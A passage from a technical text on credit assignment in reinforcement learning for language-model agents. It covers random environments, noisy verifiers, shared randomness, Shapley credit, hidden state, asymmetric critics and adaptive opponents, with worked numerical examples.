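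Branching from a restored state avoids the need for matches, but the two branches can then end differently by chance. *MAGIC* (2026) tested this in a simulated chase between several agents by adding random errors to their positions and speeds. Without noise, its method of comparing branches scored 57.6, against 34.1 for the algorithm it builds on. With heavy noise, the scores were 22.8 and 21.4. A variant without the filter that discards doubtful credit fell to 14.2, so using unreliable comparisons was worse than making no comparisons.

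### How many branches a small effect needs

Suppose a trainer wants to know whether an action raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. It runs n pairs of branches, one with the action and one without, and averages the differences in return. If all branches are independent, the variance of one difference is

0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.50

For the true difference of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, the standard error has to fall to 0.025:

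n = 0.50 / 0.025² ≈ 800

Measuring one step of one attempt this well therefore takes 800 pairs, or 1,600 branches. Even with that many, the estimate is smaller than two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the effect 80% of the time takes about 1,600 pairs, or about 3,200 branches.

If the environment and the agent's later actions were both fixed, each branch would always end the same way. The 50% and 55% would then have to be averages over many starting states, and in any one state a single pair of runs would show whether the action changes the result.

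A deterministic repository makes the environment repeatable, but the agent still samples its later actions. If that sampling alone produced the 50% and 55% success rates, the trainer would still need 800 pairs. Determinism helps by removing failures that the agent didn't cause. If outages ruin 30% of attempts, removing them would raise the success rates to 71% and 79%. The gap would be wider and the variance smaller, so about 290 pairs would be enough.

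### Sokoban and Frozen Lake

In an early comparison of the two kinds of environment, *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on Sokoban, a deterministic box-pushing puzzle, and on Frozen Lake, where the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. Each move on the ice goes in the intended direction a third of the time and sideways otherwise, so a five-move route has a 1 in 243 chance of going exactly as planned.

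After reinforcement learning, the model solved about a fifth of the puzzles in both Sokoban and Frozen Lake. When it was trained to imitate routes found by exhaustive search, it solved 74.6% of the Sokoban puzzles but only 23% of the Frozen Lake puzzles. Repeating a recorded route always works in Sokoban, but in Frozen Lake the agent slips at random and soon leaves the route. The games also differ in their rules and rewards, so randomness may not explain the whole gap.

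Luck also distorted individual lessons. In one Frozen Lake attempt, a larger model gave a poor command but earned a high reward because its character slipped in a helpful direction.

PPO did better than GRPO in Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake. PPO relies on a critic, which GRPO doesn't use, and the researchers suggest that the critic may be hard to train in Frozen Lake because similar-looking positions on the ice lead to very different outcomes.

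Many training runs eventually collapsed into what the researchers call an "echo trap". In a simple betting task, the model at first gave varied reasons for its choice and later repeated nearly the same sentence. The spread of returns within a group usually shrank before performance fell. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped at update 40 and the average reward collapsed at update 90. Deterministic Sokoban runs collapsed too, so the trap does not require a random environment. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied returns kept PPO from collapsing in Frozen Lake.

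In a follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) described a failure that is harder to notice, which they called "template collapse". The model's reasoning still varies between attempts at the same task but no longer depends on the task. They detect this by testing whether the reasoning fits its own task better than the other tasks in the batch. This measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while entropy, the usual measure of variety, had a slightly negative one.

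They trace the collapse to tasks whose returns barely vary. On those tasks, the reward contributes little to the gradient, while the terms that keep the model's outputs varied and the model close to its starting point keep their full strength. They again train only on the tasks with the most varied returns, which improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

In a random environment, this filter can select the wrong tasks. If the agent always acts correctly and a coin toss decides the result, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible for returns of 0 and 1, but the agent has nothing to learn from the task. RAGEN-2 lists environmental randomness as a source of noise in the gradient, but we can't tell from the variance of the returns whether it comes from randomness or from differences in skill.

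### Verifiers that are wrong at random

A verifier that makes random mistakes produces the same kind of misleading variance. Sakib trained agents with a grader that rejected 10% of correct results. If all eight attempts in a group are correct, the chance that the grader rejects some but not all of them is

1 − 0.9⁸ − 0.1⁸ = 57%

If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct attempts, the chance that it rejects at least one in a group of eight correct attempts is 15%. When it rejects exactly one, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.47 after division by the standard deviation and the others get +0.35, although all eight were equally good.

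Random rejections do less lasting harm than a gap in the tests that lets a shortcut pass. As with a flaky test, rejecting correct results with probability q only shrinks the expected gradient, multiplying it by 1 − q, if the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the grader also accepts a share p of wrong results, the factor is 1 − q − p. With both rates at 10%, the gradient keeps 80% of its size, and the trainer can make up for the noise with more attempts. This holds only if the error rates don't depend on what the agent did.

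### Giving both branches the same luck

A trainer who controls the random events can use the same ones in both branches. PEGASUS, a method that Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2000, does this in simulators. It draws a set of random numbers in advance and tests every policy with them, so no policy looks better merely because its random numbers were more favorable.

In the refund example, each outage would then ruin both branches of a pair or neither. The trainer would need about 420 pairs instead of 800 to detect the rise from 50% to 55%. Outages would ruin about 130 of these, leaving the 290 needed without outages.

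Even if both branches start from the same random seed, an extra tool call in one branch uses up a random number and shifts all the later ones. Sakib therefore ties each random event to the tool, the record it concerns and the number of times the agent has repeated the request, so rewording a request doesn't change the event. A simulated customer is harder to hold fixed, because it is usually another language model whose answer depends on the exact wording of the question.

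Let σ²_env be the variance in return that the random events explain and σ²_pol the rest. For two attempts at the same task,

Var(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) = 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) with separate events

Var(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) = 2σ²_pol with shared events

If the random events explain half of the variance in return, for example, sharing them halves the variance of each comparison.

The gradient can become noisier all the same. Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses between a right and a wrong action with equal probability, and the grader rejects 10% of correct results. In groups of eight, sharing the rejections lowers the variance of the comparisons by 9% but makes the variance of the gradient 2.2 times as large. A shared rejection wipes out everything the group would have taught, while separate rejections usually remove only part of it. For this kind of grader error, sharing reduces the variance of the gradient exactly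 when

E‖g‖² < (1/G²) · E[ Σ rᵢ ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖² ]

Here g is the gradient the group would give with a perfect grader, rᵢ is 1 if attempt i truly succeeded, Sᵢ is the sum of ∇log π over the steps of attempt i, and S̄ is the average of Sᵢ over the group. Sharing therefore helps when the successful attempts differ a lot from the rest of the group but their combined gradient is small.

The condition held in Sakib's agents. At all eight checkpoints tested, sharing lowered gradient variance, by 21% to 30% for grader errors and by 40% to 63% for tool faults. The benefit for learning was less clear. With tool faults, sharing raised final success by 5.1 percentage points on average and helped in all three pairs of runs, but it did not meet Sakib's preregistered criterion for the learning curve. With grader errors, sharing made no measurable difference.

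Sharing leaves the faults in the training data, which is useful because a deployed agent will encounter them. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) uses noisy environments to make agents more robust.

### Subtracting luck that the trainer can measure

In 2018, Hongzi Mao and colleagues proposed a baseline for random events that can be recorded but not repeated. Suppose an agent schedules jobs on a group of computers and is penalised for waiting time. On a busy day it earns −99 for a good decision and −101 for a bad one, and on a quiet day −9 or −11. If good and bad decisions are equally common, and so are busy and quiet days, the ordinary baseline is the average reward, −55. Subtracting it gives a good decision +46 on a quiet day and −44 on a busy one. A baseline that accounts for which jobs arrived is −100 on the busy day and −10 on the quiet one, so a good decision always gets +1 and a bad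 one −1.

The baseline can use the arrivals without biasing the gradient because the agent can't affect them. The hindsight baseline of Mesnard and colleagues relies on the same condition, but their method has to learn which information is independent of the agent, whereas here the trainer knows this in advance.

If the odds are also known, as with shuffled cards, the trainer can calculate how lucky each event was. AIVAT, which Neil Burch and colleagues developed to evaluate poker players, corrects the return after every chance event:

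R* = R − Σ [ u(s′) − Σₓ P(x) u(x) ]

Here s′ is the state that followed the event, x runs over all the states that could have followed, and u is any estimate of a state's value. Each bracket is zero on average whatever estimate is used, so a bad estimate can make the result noisier but can't bias it.

Suppose a server's downloads work 80% of the time. The trainer estimates the value at 0.6 after a successful download and 0.2 after a failure, while the true values are 1 and 0. The expected estimate is 0.52. The correction subtracts 0.08 from a return of 1 and adds 0.32 to a return of 0, giving 0.92 and 0.32. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.058. With the true values, the corrected return would always be 0.8.

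In no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed for a statistically clear result by more than a factor of ten. Part of the gain came from a second correction, which accounts for the random choices of players whose strategy is known. A trainer can compute the probabilities of its own agent's actions, so this correction could in principle also reduce the sampling noise that remains in a deterministic repository. But a language model has too many possible actions to average over all of them, so the trainer would have to estimate the average from a sample.

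### Changing the actions and keeping the luck

A trainer can also take a finished attempt and ask how it would have gone with different actions and the same luck. The method in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, from Li and colleagues, replaces a random subset Z of the actions with fresh ones from the policy and simulates the result. Wherever the new attempt matches the old one in both state and action, the simulation reuses the recorded chance event. Elsewhere it draws a new one. If Y is the original return and Y_Z the simulated one, the replaced actions together contributed f(Z) = Y − Y_Z. The credit for step t is its average addition to this difference:

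φₜ = Σ w(Z) · [ f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z) ]

The sum is over all subsets that exclude t, and the weights w come from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. The policy gradient stays the same on average, but the luck that both attempts share cancels out.

The SkillLuck test extends the choice between a skill branch and a luck branch to 100 steps, of which only the first and last actions matter. Without added noise, several older methods matched or beat the Shapley method. When the rewards had added noise with a standard deviation of 3, more than six times the difference in value between the branches, the Shapley method outperformed all the others, and PPO and REINFORCE failed.

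The method simulated one extra attempt for each real one and needed at most a quarter as many attempts as the older methods. However, SkillLuck is a tiny artificial task, and Li and colleagues expect little gain in learning speed in deterministic environments, which have no luck to cancel.

This approach needs a simulator. A live environment doesn't come with one, but a trained world model, which predicts the result of an action, can take its place. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) explains the idea with a boat in an unseen current. Suppose the model predicts that heading north will take the boat 10 metres north, but it ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east. The current must have added the 3 metres. To find out what heading east would have done, the model adds the same drift to its ordinary prediction of 10 metres east, which gives 13 metres east. This is exact if the current pushes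 the boat equally on every heading, and wrong otherwise.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit by comparing a real attempt with predicted alternatives. From a state in the real attempt, a model generates several alternative attempts in which random events turn out the same way, and their average return serves as the baseline. This is easier than ordinary prediction because the model only has to work out what the action changes and can copy the rest from the recording of the real attempt.

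As with two bets on one dice roll, sharing luck helps only if it affects the actions in a similar way. Let σ_luck be the standard deviation of the part of the return that depends on chance alone, and σ_inter that of the changes chance makes to an action's effect. With m attempts in a comparison, including the real one, the variance is sure to fall below that of independent branches if

σ_luck ≥ (1 + √(m + 4)) · σ_inter

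For four attempts, luck has to vary about 3.8 times as much as the effect of the action does.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where the player jumps over or ducks under random obstacles. They trained an image-generating model on ordinary recordings of play. To change an action, they ran the model backwards to recover the noise that would have produced the recorded picture, then forwards with the new action. The obstacles stayed mostly where they were. The table gives the share of obstacles that the agent hit, over 15 training runs:

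| Source of the branches | New obstacles in each branch | Same obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Real game | 7.3% ± 14.2 | 3.3% ± 0.4 |
| Learned model | 7.9% ± 14.1 | 3.8% ± 1.2 |

The spread with new obstacles is about twice the average, which suggests that a few runs failed badly and the rest did well. Keeping the obstacles fixed mainly prevented such failures. A learned model also adds a risk, because its errors bias the credit. Kim and colleagues prove that this bias grows no faster than the model's error in predicting returns.

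### Replaying an advertising auction

*CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to the advertising search of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. For each request, a language model writes five search queries, the system pools the advertisements they find, and an auction picks the winners. Only the whole set receives a reward. Each query's contribution depends on the others, because two queries may find the same advertisements.

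CASI saves the search results of all five queries and scores each of their 31 combinations. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the total score among the queries. Queries with above-average credit get a higher advantage than the attempt as a whole, and the others get a lower one. Auctions are too slow to run for every combination during training, so a fixed program estimates the scores. This removes the auction's randomness from the comparison but adds the program's errors.

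To check those errors, the researchers replayed real auctions for 1,200 requests. The same combination of queries could get different results in different replays, so they ran each at least three times and took the median. When adding a query changed the replayed result, the scoring program predicted the direction correctly only 59% of the time. Shapley credit from the program was still somewhat closer to the credit from the replays than scores for each query alone were. This advantage disappeared with a different scoring program.

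The trained models differed more clearly. On 1,000 new requests, the value of the replayed auctions was:

| Training | Auction value |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.3 |
| Same credit for all queries | 43.3 ± 4.7 |
| Each query scored alone | 55.0 ± 4.0 |
| CASI | 66.7 ± 3.4 |

Across five training runs per method, only CASI improved on the starting model. In a seven-day randomised test on 10% of real traffic, the CASI model raised the company's measure of advertiser value by 3.51% over the existing production system. The test didn't compare it with the same model trained by another credit method, so the gain can't be attributed to the credit method alone.

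### Does success fall exponentially with length?

Ding and Wang argue that agents need deterministic environments because small failures compound. If each step of a task succeeds with probability δ, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability

P = δᵏ

An agent that buys supplies might have to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes to the product, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. All six steps succeed in 53% of attempts at δ = 0.9 and in 26% at δ = 0.8.

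The formula assumes that the steps fail independently and that the agent never retries. If one outage affects either all six steps or none, the chain succeeds 90% of the time at δ = 0.9. If failures are independent and the agent may try each step twice, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the chain 94%. Ding and Wang reply that retries use up a limited budget and don't help while an outage lasts. The exponential decline applies to agents that can't recover, but not to long tasks in general.

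Ding and Wang define δ as the probability that a response is correct, so the formula doesn't measure determinism in the usual sense. They note that an environment that always returns the same wrong answer has δ = 0. Correctness and repeatability affect credit assignment differently. A price service that is always wrong in the same way may make every purchase fail, but it adds no randomness to the returns, whereas one that is right 90% of the time has a much higher δ and adds randomness at every call.

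Under their proposition, the number of samples needed for learning also grows at least in proportion to 1/δ. The refund example is consistent with this if δ is the 70% chance of avoiding an outage. Training takes about 290 pairs without outages and about 290 / 0.7, or 420, with shared outages. It takes 800 with independent outages, because failures caused by outages can't be distinguished from other failures.

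## Hidden state

An agent that buys a train ticket online sees the page in its browser but not the seat counts in the company's database or the time left before its session expires, either of which can decide whether the purchase succeeds. Researchers describe such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP adds a set of observations to the ordinary decision process, along with a rule O(o | s) that gives the probability of observation o in state s. In this section, s is the state of the environment alone and doesn't include the text the agent has read.

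The agent has to act on its history, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), so its policy is π(a | h). The value of a history is an average over the states that the environment might be in:

V(h) = Σₛ P(s | h) V(h, s)

V(h, s) is the expected return when the agent has history h and the environment is in state s.

The policy gradient still works. The probability of a trajectory now includes the observation rule as well as the transition rule, but neither depends on the model's parameters θ, so both drop out:

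∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Giving every step the same credit is therefore still right on average, however much of the state is hidden. Hidden state becomes a problem when a trainer wants more precise credit for each step.

### What the agent can't see and what the trainer can't see

A coding agent sees only the files it opens, but its trainer can read and restore the whole repository. On a live website, as Zhang points out, the agent can't see session data or server-side logic. The trainer usually can't see them either, and can't restore the server.

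Credit assignment suffers more when state is hidden from the trainer than when it is hidden from the agent. Suppose a web form has ten yes-or-no fields and accepts only one combination, which never changes. A random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, and the agent learns only whether the form accepted its answers. If the trainer can read the server's log afterwards and see which fields were wrong, one failed attempt reveals the whole combination, even though the log gives the agent no extra information during the attempt.

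*Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) studies this arrangement in general. The trainer learns the hidden states after each attempt, but the policy never sees them while it acts. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) restates the main result. Over T attempts, the total shortfall from the best policy grows no faster, apart from logarithmic factors, than

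poly(H) · √((SO + SA) T)

where H is the number of steps per attempt, poly(H) is a polynomial in H, and S, O and A are the numbers of states, observations and actions. In the form without a server log, by contrast, each extra field doubles the number of attempts needed. The bound is of little practical use for a repository, which has far too many possible states, but it shows that an agent's blindness need not make learning slow if the trainer can see.

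A trainer who can't see the full state may also treat two different states as the same one. Suppose two attempts reach the same checkout page, but the session has expired in one of them. GiGPO would compare their next actions as if they came from the same state. Its credit would be noisier but still roughly right on average, because it scores each action by the return of its own attempt. GraphGPO's credit could be systematically wrong, because it would treat the route one attempt took from this page to success as open to the other attempt, where the same clicks fail.

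The agent's ignorance of the state lowers the best success rate that any policy can reach, and it makes success depend on steps that only gather information. But a trainer who knows the state can often work out which steps those were.

### Mistakes, gaps and sensible checks

When an action looks bad after a failure, the agent may have chosen poorly, lacked information it couldn't get, or sensibly looked for information and found none. Zhang observes that most current methods don't separate these cases. Variants of the date-parsing repair show why the three cases need different credit.

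Suppose the file the agent opens at step 3 contains a warning that another module depends on a particular line. At step 6, the agent changes that line needlessly. Because the agent had read the warning, the edit was a poor decision and should get negative credit.

Now suppose the agent skips the needless edit, but the verifier has a hidden test for the date 03/04. Half of all projects put the day first, and nothing in this one shows which order it uses. At step 5 the agent assumes that the month comes first and fails the test. Either assumption had a 50% chance of passing, so the choice has an advantage of zero and the failure is due to missing information. GRPO would still penalise every step.

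In the third variant, half of all projects state the order in their changelog. The agent can open the changelog at step 4 or skip it. It always succeeds if it knows the order, and succeeds half the time if it has to guess. Opening the changelog therefore gives a 75% chance of success, compared with 50% for skipping it. If the agent opens it half the time, the starting value is 0.625 and opening it has an advantage of +0.125.

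In this project the changelog doesn't mention the order. After the agent reads it, the predicted chance of success falls from 0.625 to 0.5, so a method that credits the change in predicted success gives the step −0.125. That would discourage a sensible check because it happened to find nothing. A trainer with the repository can search the files to see whether they contain the answer, but on a live website the trainer often can't tell whether another click would have revealed it.

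### What a log can't settle

The earlier stale build cache example illustrated an impossibility result by Zhang. The proof needs only a hidden fair coin, which lands on 1 or 0 before each attempt. Whoever acts can see the coin and takes the action with the same number. The log never records the coin and contains the same text before every action, and the return is always 1.

Let R¹ be the return that action 1 would bring in a given attempt, and R⁰ the return that action 0 would bring. Each attempt reveals only one of the two. The unseen returns can be filled in as follows:

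| World | Coin and action | R¹ | R⁰ | Effect, R¹ − R⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 helps | 1 | 1 (seen) | 0 (unseen) | +1 |
| Action 1 helps | 0 | 1 (unseen) | 1 (seen) | 0 |
| Action 1 harms | 1 | 1 (seen) | 1 (unseen) | 0 |
| Action 1 harms | 0 | 0 (unseen) | 1 (seen) | −1 |

Each side of the coin comes up half the time, so the average effect is +½ in the first world and −½ in the second. The rest of the proof takes three steps:

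1. In both worlds, half the records show action 1 with a return of 1, and half show action 0 with a return of 1. The logs are identical.
2. Any method that uses only the logs must therefore give the same answer in both worlds.
3. The correct answers have opposite signs, so the method is wrong in at least one world.

Even logging the coin doesn't help, because nobody took action 0 when the coin showed 1. Someone has to try the missing combinations, for example from a restored state.

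Another way is to choose the action without looking at the coin. In the helping world, action 1 would then always succeed and action 0 would succeed half the time. In the harming world the reverse would hold, so an ordinary log would be enough to tell the two worlds apart. A language model chooses this way by default, because nothing outside its context can influence which action it samples. The impossibility result therefore doesn't undermine a policy gradient computed from an agent's own, fully recorded attempts, but it does apply to logs of human engineers who knew things they didn't write down. It also applies when a trainer pools all attempts that reached the same web page and ignores what the agents had read on earlier pages, since that reading can affect both the action and the result.

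### Counting surprises as luck

In their 2026 work on Direct Advantage Estimation, Pan and Schölkopf extended their split of the return into skill and luck to agents that can't see the state. They replace each state with the agent's history. The advantage is A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h), and, with a discount factor of 1, the luck term is

B(hₜ, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁) = rₜ + V(hₜ₊₁) − Q(hₜ, aₜ)

A and B add up to rₜ + V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ), so the intermediate values cancel as before:

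R(τ) = V(h₁) + Σ A(hₜ, aₜ) + Σ B(hₜ, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁)

B averages zero over the rewards and observations that could follow the action. In the changelog example, Q is 0.75, and the luck term is +0.25 if the changelog states the order and −0.25 if it doesn't. The advantage of opening the changelog is +0.125 in both cases, so the action gets positive credit even when the changelog doesn't state the order.

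Nothing in that repository is random, so opening the changelog shows the same text every time. The result is a matter of luck only because the agent doesn't have the text until it opens the file. A deterministic environment therefore removes the luck term for a trainer who knows the state, but the term remains for a critic limited to the agent's information.

Pan and Schölkopf saw this in their tests on Atari games, which are largely deterministic. When they replaced the agent's long-term memory with a view of the last four frames, its average score fell from 2.79 to 2.33. In Pong, where almost everything is visible, both agents were nearly certain of what they would see next. In BattleZone, where the player drives a tank and sees only part of the surroundings, the agent with the longer memory became much more certain than the four-frame agent, so much of the game's apparent randomness came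 from information that the four-frame agent had seen and lost.

### Critics that know more than the agent

A trainer who has information hidden from the agent can give it to the critic. The agent runs without the critic after training, so it doesn't need the hidden information then. Robotics researchers often train agents this way in simulators, giving the critic the simulator's true state.

*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) showed that a critic which sees only the state can mislead the agent. One of the paper's test tasks has a fork with heaven on one side and hell on the other, and the agent can find out which is which only by visiting a priest first. The state includes the agent's position and the location of heaven, but not whether the agent has visited the priest.

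Suppose half the agents that reach the fork have made the visit and always choose correctly, while the others guess. The true values are 1 and 0.5, but a critic given only the state has to predict the average, 0.75, for both, so it can't credit the visit for the improvement. A critic given only the files in a repository would likewise be unable to credit the agent for reading them, because reading doesn't change them.

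The remedy is to give the critic both the history and the state. By the formula for V(h) above, this critic's predictions, when correct, average to the value the policy gradient needs, so the extra information adds no bias. Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs each. The critic with both inputs was among the best on every task and the only one that learned the two versions of the heaven-and-hell task at all. The critic with only the state was competitive on one task and failed, learned poorly or became unstable on the rest.

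Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that a critic can use the state and the policy's own memory in place of the full history. The agent's future actions depend on the past only through its memory, and everything else depends on the state. For a language model, the memory is the text in its context. In a simulated chase between two drones, this critic learned faster than one that kept a separate memory of its own. It was only slightly better than a critic with the state alone, even when a wall could hide the target, so the bias of a state-only critic doesn't always do much harm.

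#### A critic with the reference solution

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to agents that write code with a human partner. The agent gets a rough description of a Python function and can ask about the details for up to ten rounds. Another language model plays the human and answers from the reference code, which the agent never sees. The agent succeeds if its function passes ten hidden tests.

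The critic sees the conversation and the reference code, c. It scores a response of L tokens by how much more probable the response has become under the critic than under a frozen copy of the original model:

A(h, a, c) = (1/L) Σ [ log p_critic(token) − log p_frozen(token) ]

Training uses pairs of attempts at the same task, one better (+) and one worse (−), and minimises

−log σ( β Σ A⁺ − β Σ A⁻ )

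where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant and each sum runs over the turns of one attempt. This loss constrains only the totals. The critic has to learn how to divide them among turns from patterns that recur across many pairs.

To train the agent, the researchers sample 16 possible responses at each turn and rank them with the critic. They then make responses from the top half more likely and those from the bottom half less likely, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method for learning from such pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model had these success rates:

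| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful attempts | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole attempts, no critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference code | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

Without the reference code, having a critic was worse than having none. But even with the reference code, an untrained language model was much less useful than the trained critic for choosing between responses, because their length and format easily skewed its judgments.

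Ranking responses can also introduce a bias against asking questions. Suppose the description doesn't say whether to round halves up or down, and both are equally common. Guessing succeeds only when the guess is right, which is half the time, while asking succeeds 90% of the time. But in any single task, a critic with access to the answer correctly ranks the right guess first, the question second and the wrong guess last. If 6 of the 16 responses are questions and 5 are guesses each way, the top half contains the 5 right guesses and 3 questions, and the bottom half contains the rest. Across tasks, questions and guesses land in the top half equally often, so training doesn't favour asking. The full advantages would favour it, but ranking discards their sizes. The agent still improved overall, as the table shows.

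#### A critic with the answer to a search

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, trained agents that answer questions with a search engine. After each attempt, a frozen language model reads the whole transcript and the correct answer, and labels every search good (1) or bad (0). The credit for turn t is

Ãₜ = α · ℓₜ / (Σ ℓᵤ + ε) + (1 − α) · A_GRPO

where ℓₜ is the label, the sum covers all turns u of the attempt, ε is a small constant and α was 0.25 in the best runs. On four sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 35.3 with only the outcome reward, 36.6 when the judge didn't see the correct answer and 38.4 when it did. Most of the last gain came from one set, Bamboogle, where the score rose from 41.6 to 47.2. On HotpotQA it fell slightly.

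In a sample of 20 attempts, the labels agreed with human annotators more often than the outcome reward did. But the judge is told to assess whether a search led to useful information, which depends on what the search found, so a sensible search that finds nothing can get the same label as a foolish one. The formula also divides a fixed amount among the good searches. A single good search gets +0.25 from the first term, while each of four good searches gets about +0.06, even if the answer required all four.

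*RELACE* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the policy to compute the probability of each action with and without information about how the attempt ended, then weights the action's return by the ratio of the two probabilities. Unlike HCAPO, which can favour predictable actions, RELACE gives little extra weight to an action that was already almost certain. But it also compares actions from matched environment states, and on a live website the trainer may not be able to tell whether two states match.

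### Failing to remember and failing to assign credit

An agent can fail because it forgot what the changelog said, or because it never learned that opening it was worthwhile. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) measured these two problems separately in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*. They define a policy's memory length as the number of recent observations its actions depend on, and the credit assignment length as the number of steps before the best action has earned more total reward than any other. If the only reward comes at the end, the first action's credit assignment length is the length of the whole task.

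Their test is a corridor that ends in a junction, with a goal on one side. In the passive version, the agent sees a sign for the goal at the start and has to remember it until the junction. The agent loses reward at once if it falls behind on the way, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the active version, the sign is one step behind the starting point. The agent has to step back to read it, and this step increases its reward only at the junction.

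Transformer agents solved the passive version with corridors of up to 1,500 steps, while agents with an older kind of memory network began to fail at 250. In the active version, both kinds failed at 250 steps, although the transformers clearly had enough memory and did reach the junction. Adding layers helped with credit assignment lengths of up to about 100 but not with longer ones. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the exact limits don't carry over to large language models, but the distinction between memory and credit assignment does. A longer context window lets a coding agent keep a changelog entry in view for a hundred steps, but the training algorithm still has to credit the success to opening the changelog.

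Restoring the starting state would let a trainer compare stepping back with walking straight on, but at first there might be no difference. An agent that hasn't learned to follow the sign does no better after reading it. It has to read the sign by chance often enough to learn what it means before stepping back earns any credit.

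## Environments defended by an adversary

A random outage is equally likely whatever the agent does, so its effect averages out over many attempts. But an opponent responds to the agent, and its responses may change because of what the agent did in earlier attempts.

A trainer can still treat an opponent with a fixed strategy as part of the environment. If μ(b | s, a) is the probability that the opponent answers action a in state s with move b, the next state follows the rule

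P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s, a) P(s′ | s, a, b)

This is an ordinary transition rule, even though the opponent reacts to every move. The difficulty begins when μ itself depends on the agent's policy. The derivation of the policy gradient dropped the environment's terms because they did not depend on the parameters θ. With an opponent that adapts to the policy, one of them stays:

∇J = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ] + E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log μ_θ(bₜ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

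The second term is the effect of the agent's policy on the opponent's behaviour. Ordinary training omits it because the trainer rarely knows how the opponent learns.

### When old credit has the wrong sign

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between actions A and B. Action A succeeds 70% of the time until the defender adapts and 20% of the time afterwards. Action B succeeds 40% of the time throughout.

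| Period | Average success | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defender adapts | 55% | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Afterwards | 30% | −0.10 | +0.10 |

If 80% of the stored attempts come from the first period, A's average success rate in the data is 60%, and the trainer keeps reinforcing A, which is now the worse action. This continues until the share of old attempts falls below 40%. Adding more old attempts increases the statistical confidence in the wrong answer. If A's success rate had switched between 70% and 20% at random, the average over both periods would have been the right forecast.

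Using only fresh attempts doesn't fully solve the problem. Let p be the share of attempts in which the agent uses A, and suppose the defender's response lowers A's success rate to 0.7 − 0.5p. The overall success rate is then

J(p) = p(0.7 − 0.5p) + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.3p − 0.5p²

A trainer that compares the two actions against the current defender raises p until both succeed equally often, at p = 0.6. The agent then succeeds 40% of the time, the same as if it never used A. The best choice is p = 0.3, which gives 44.5%. Each comparison is accurate for the current defender, but it doesn't account for the defender getting better at stopping A as the agent uses A more.

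Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, made the same distinction for repeated decisions. Let fₜ be the loss in round t, which may depend on all the actions so far, X₁ to Xₜ. Two measures compare the learner with a fixed action y:

Regret = E Σ [ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y) ]

Policy regret = E Σ [ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y) ]

Ordinary regret compares the learner's result with what changing one action would have earned if the opponent had still reacted to the original history. Policy regret is the same comparison with the opponent reacting to the alternative from the start. Suppose the first action decides whether the learner loses every later round. Ordinary regret is then zero, because no later action makes any difference, but policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. No learner can avoid this growth against every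 opponent.

The learner can have a guarantee on policy regret if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. The learner repeats each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and learns from the average loss in the block. With a memory of 10 rounds and blocks of 100, actions from earlier blocks can affect only the first 10 rounds of each block. An algorithm whose ordinary regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T then has policy regret that grows no faster than T^(2/3). The guarantee does not cover a defender that keeps permanent records.

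### Self-play and a baseline for each role

In self-play, a model trains against itself, so its opponent improves as it does. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models this way on tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game and a negotiation game. One model played both roles, and a win for one role was a loss for the other.

The roles may not be equally easy. Suppose the player who moves first wins 80% of games, with a return of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average return over both roles is zero, so a shared baseline gives the first player +1 for a win that mostly reflects its position. SPIRAL keeps a running average for each game G and role p:

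b ← αb + (1 − α)R, A = R − b

α sets how slowly the average changes. The baseline settles near +0.6 for the first player and −0.6 for the second. A win then gives the first player a credit of +0.4 and the second +1.6, and the average squared credit falls from 1 to 0.64. In one experiment without separate baselines, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With separate baselines, the score rose from 40% to 47%. But SPIRAL still gives every turn by the same player the same credit, so it corrects for the player's role but doesn't identify which moves mattered.

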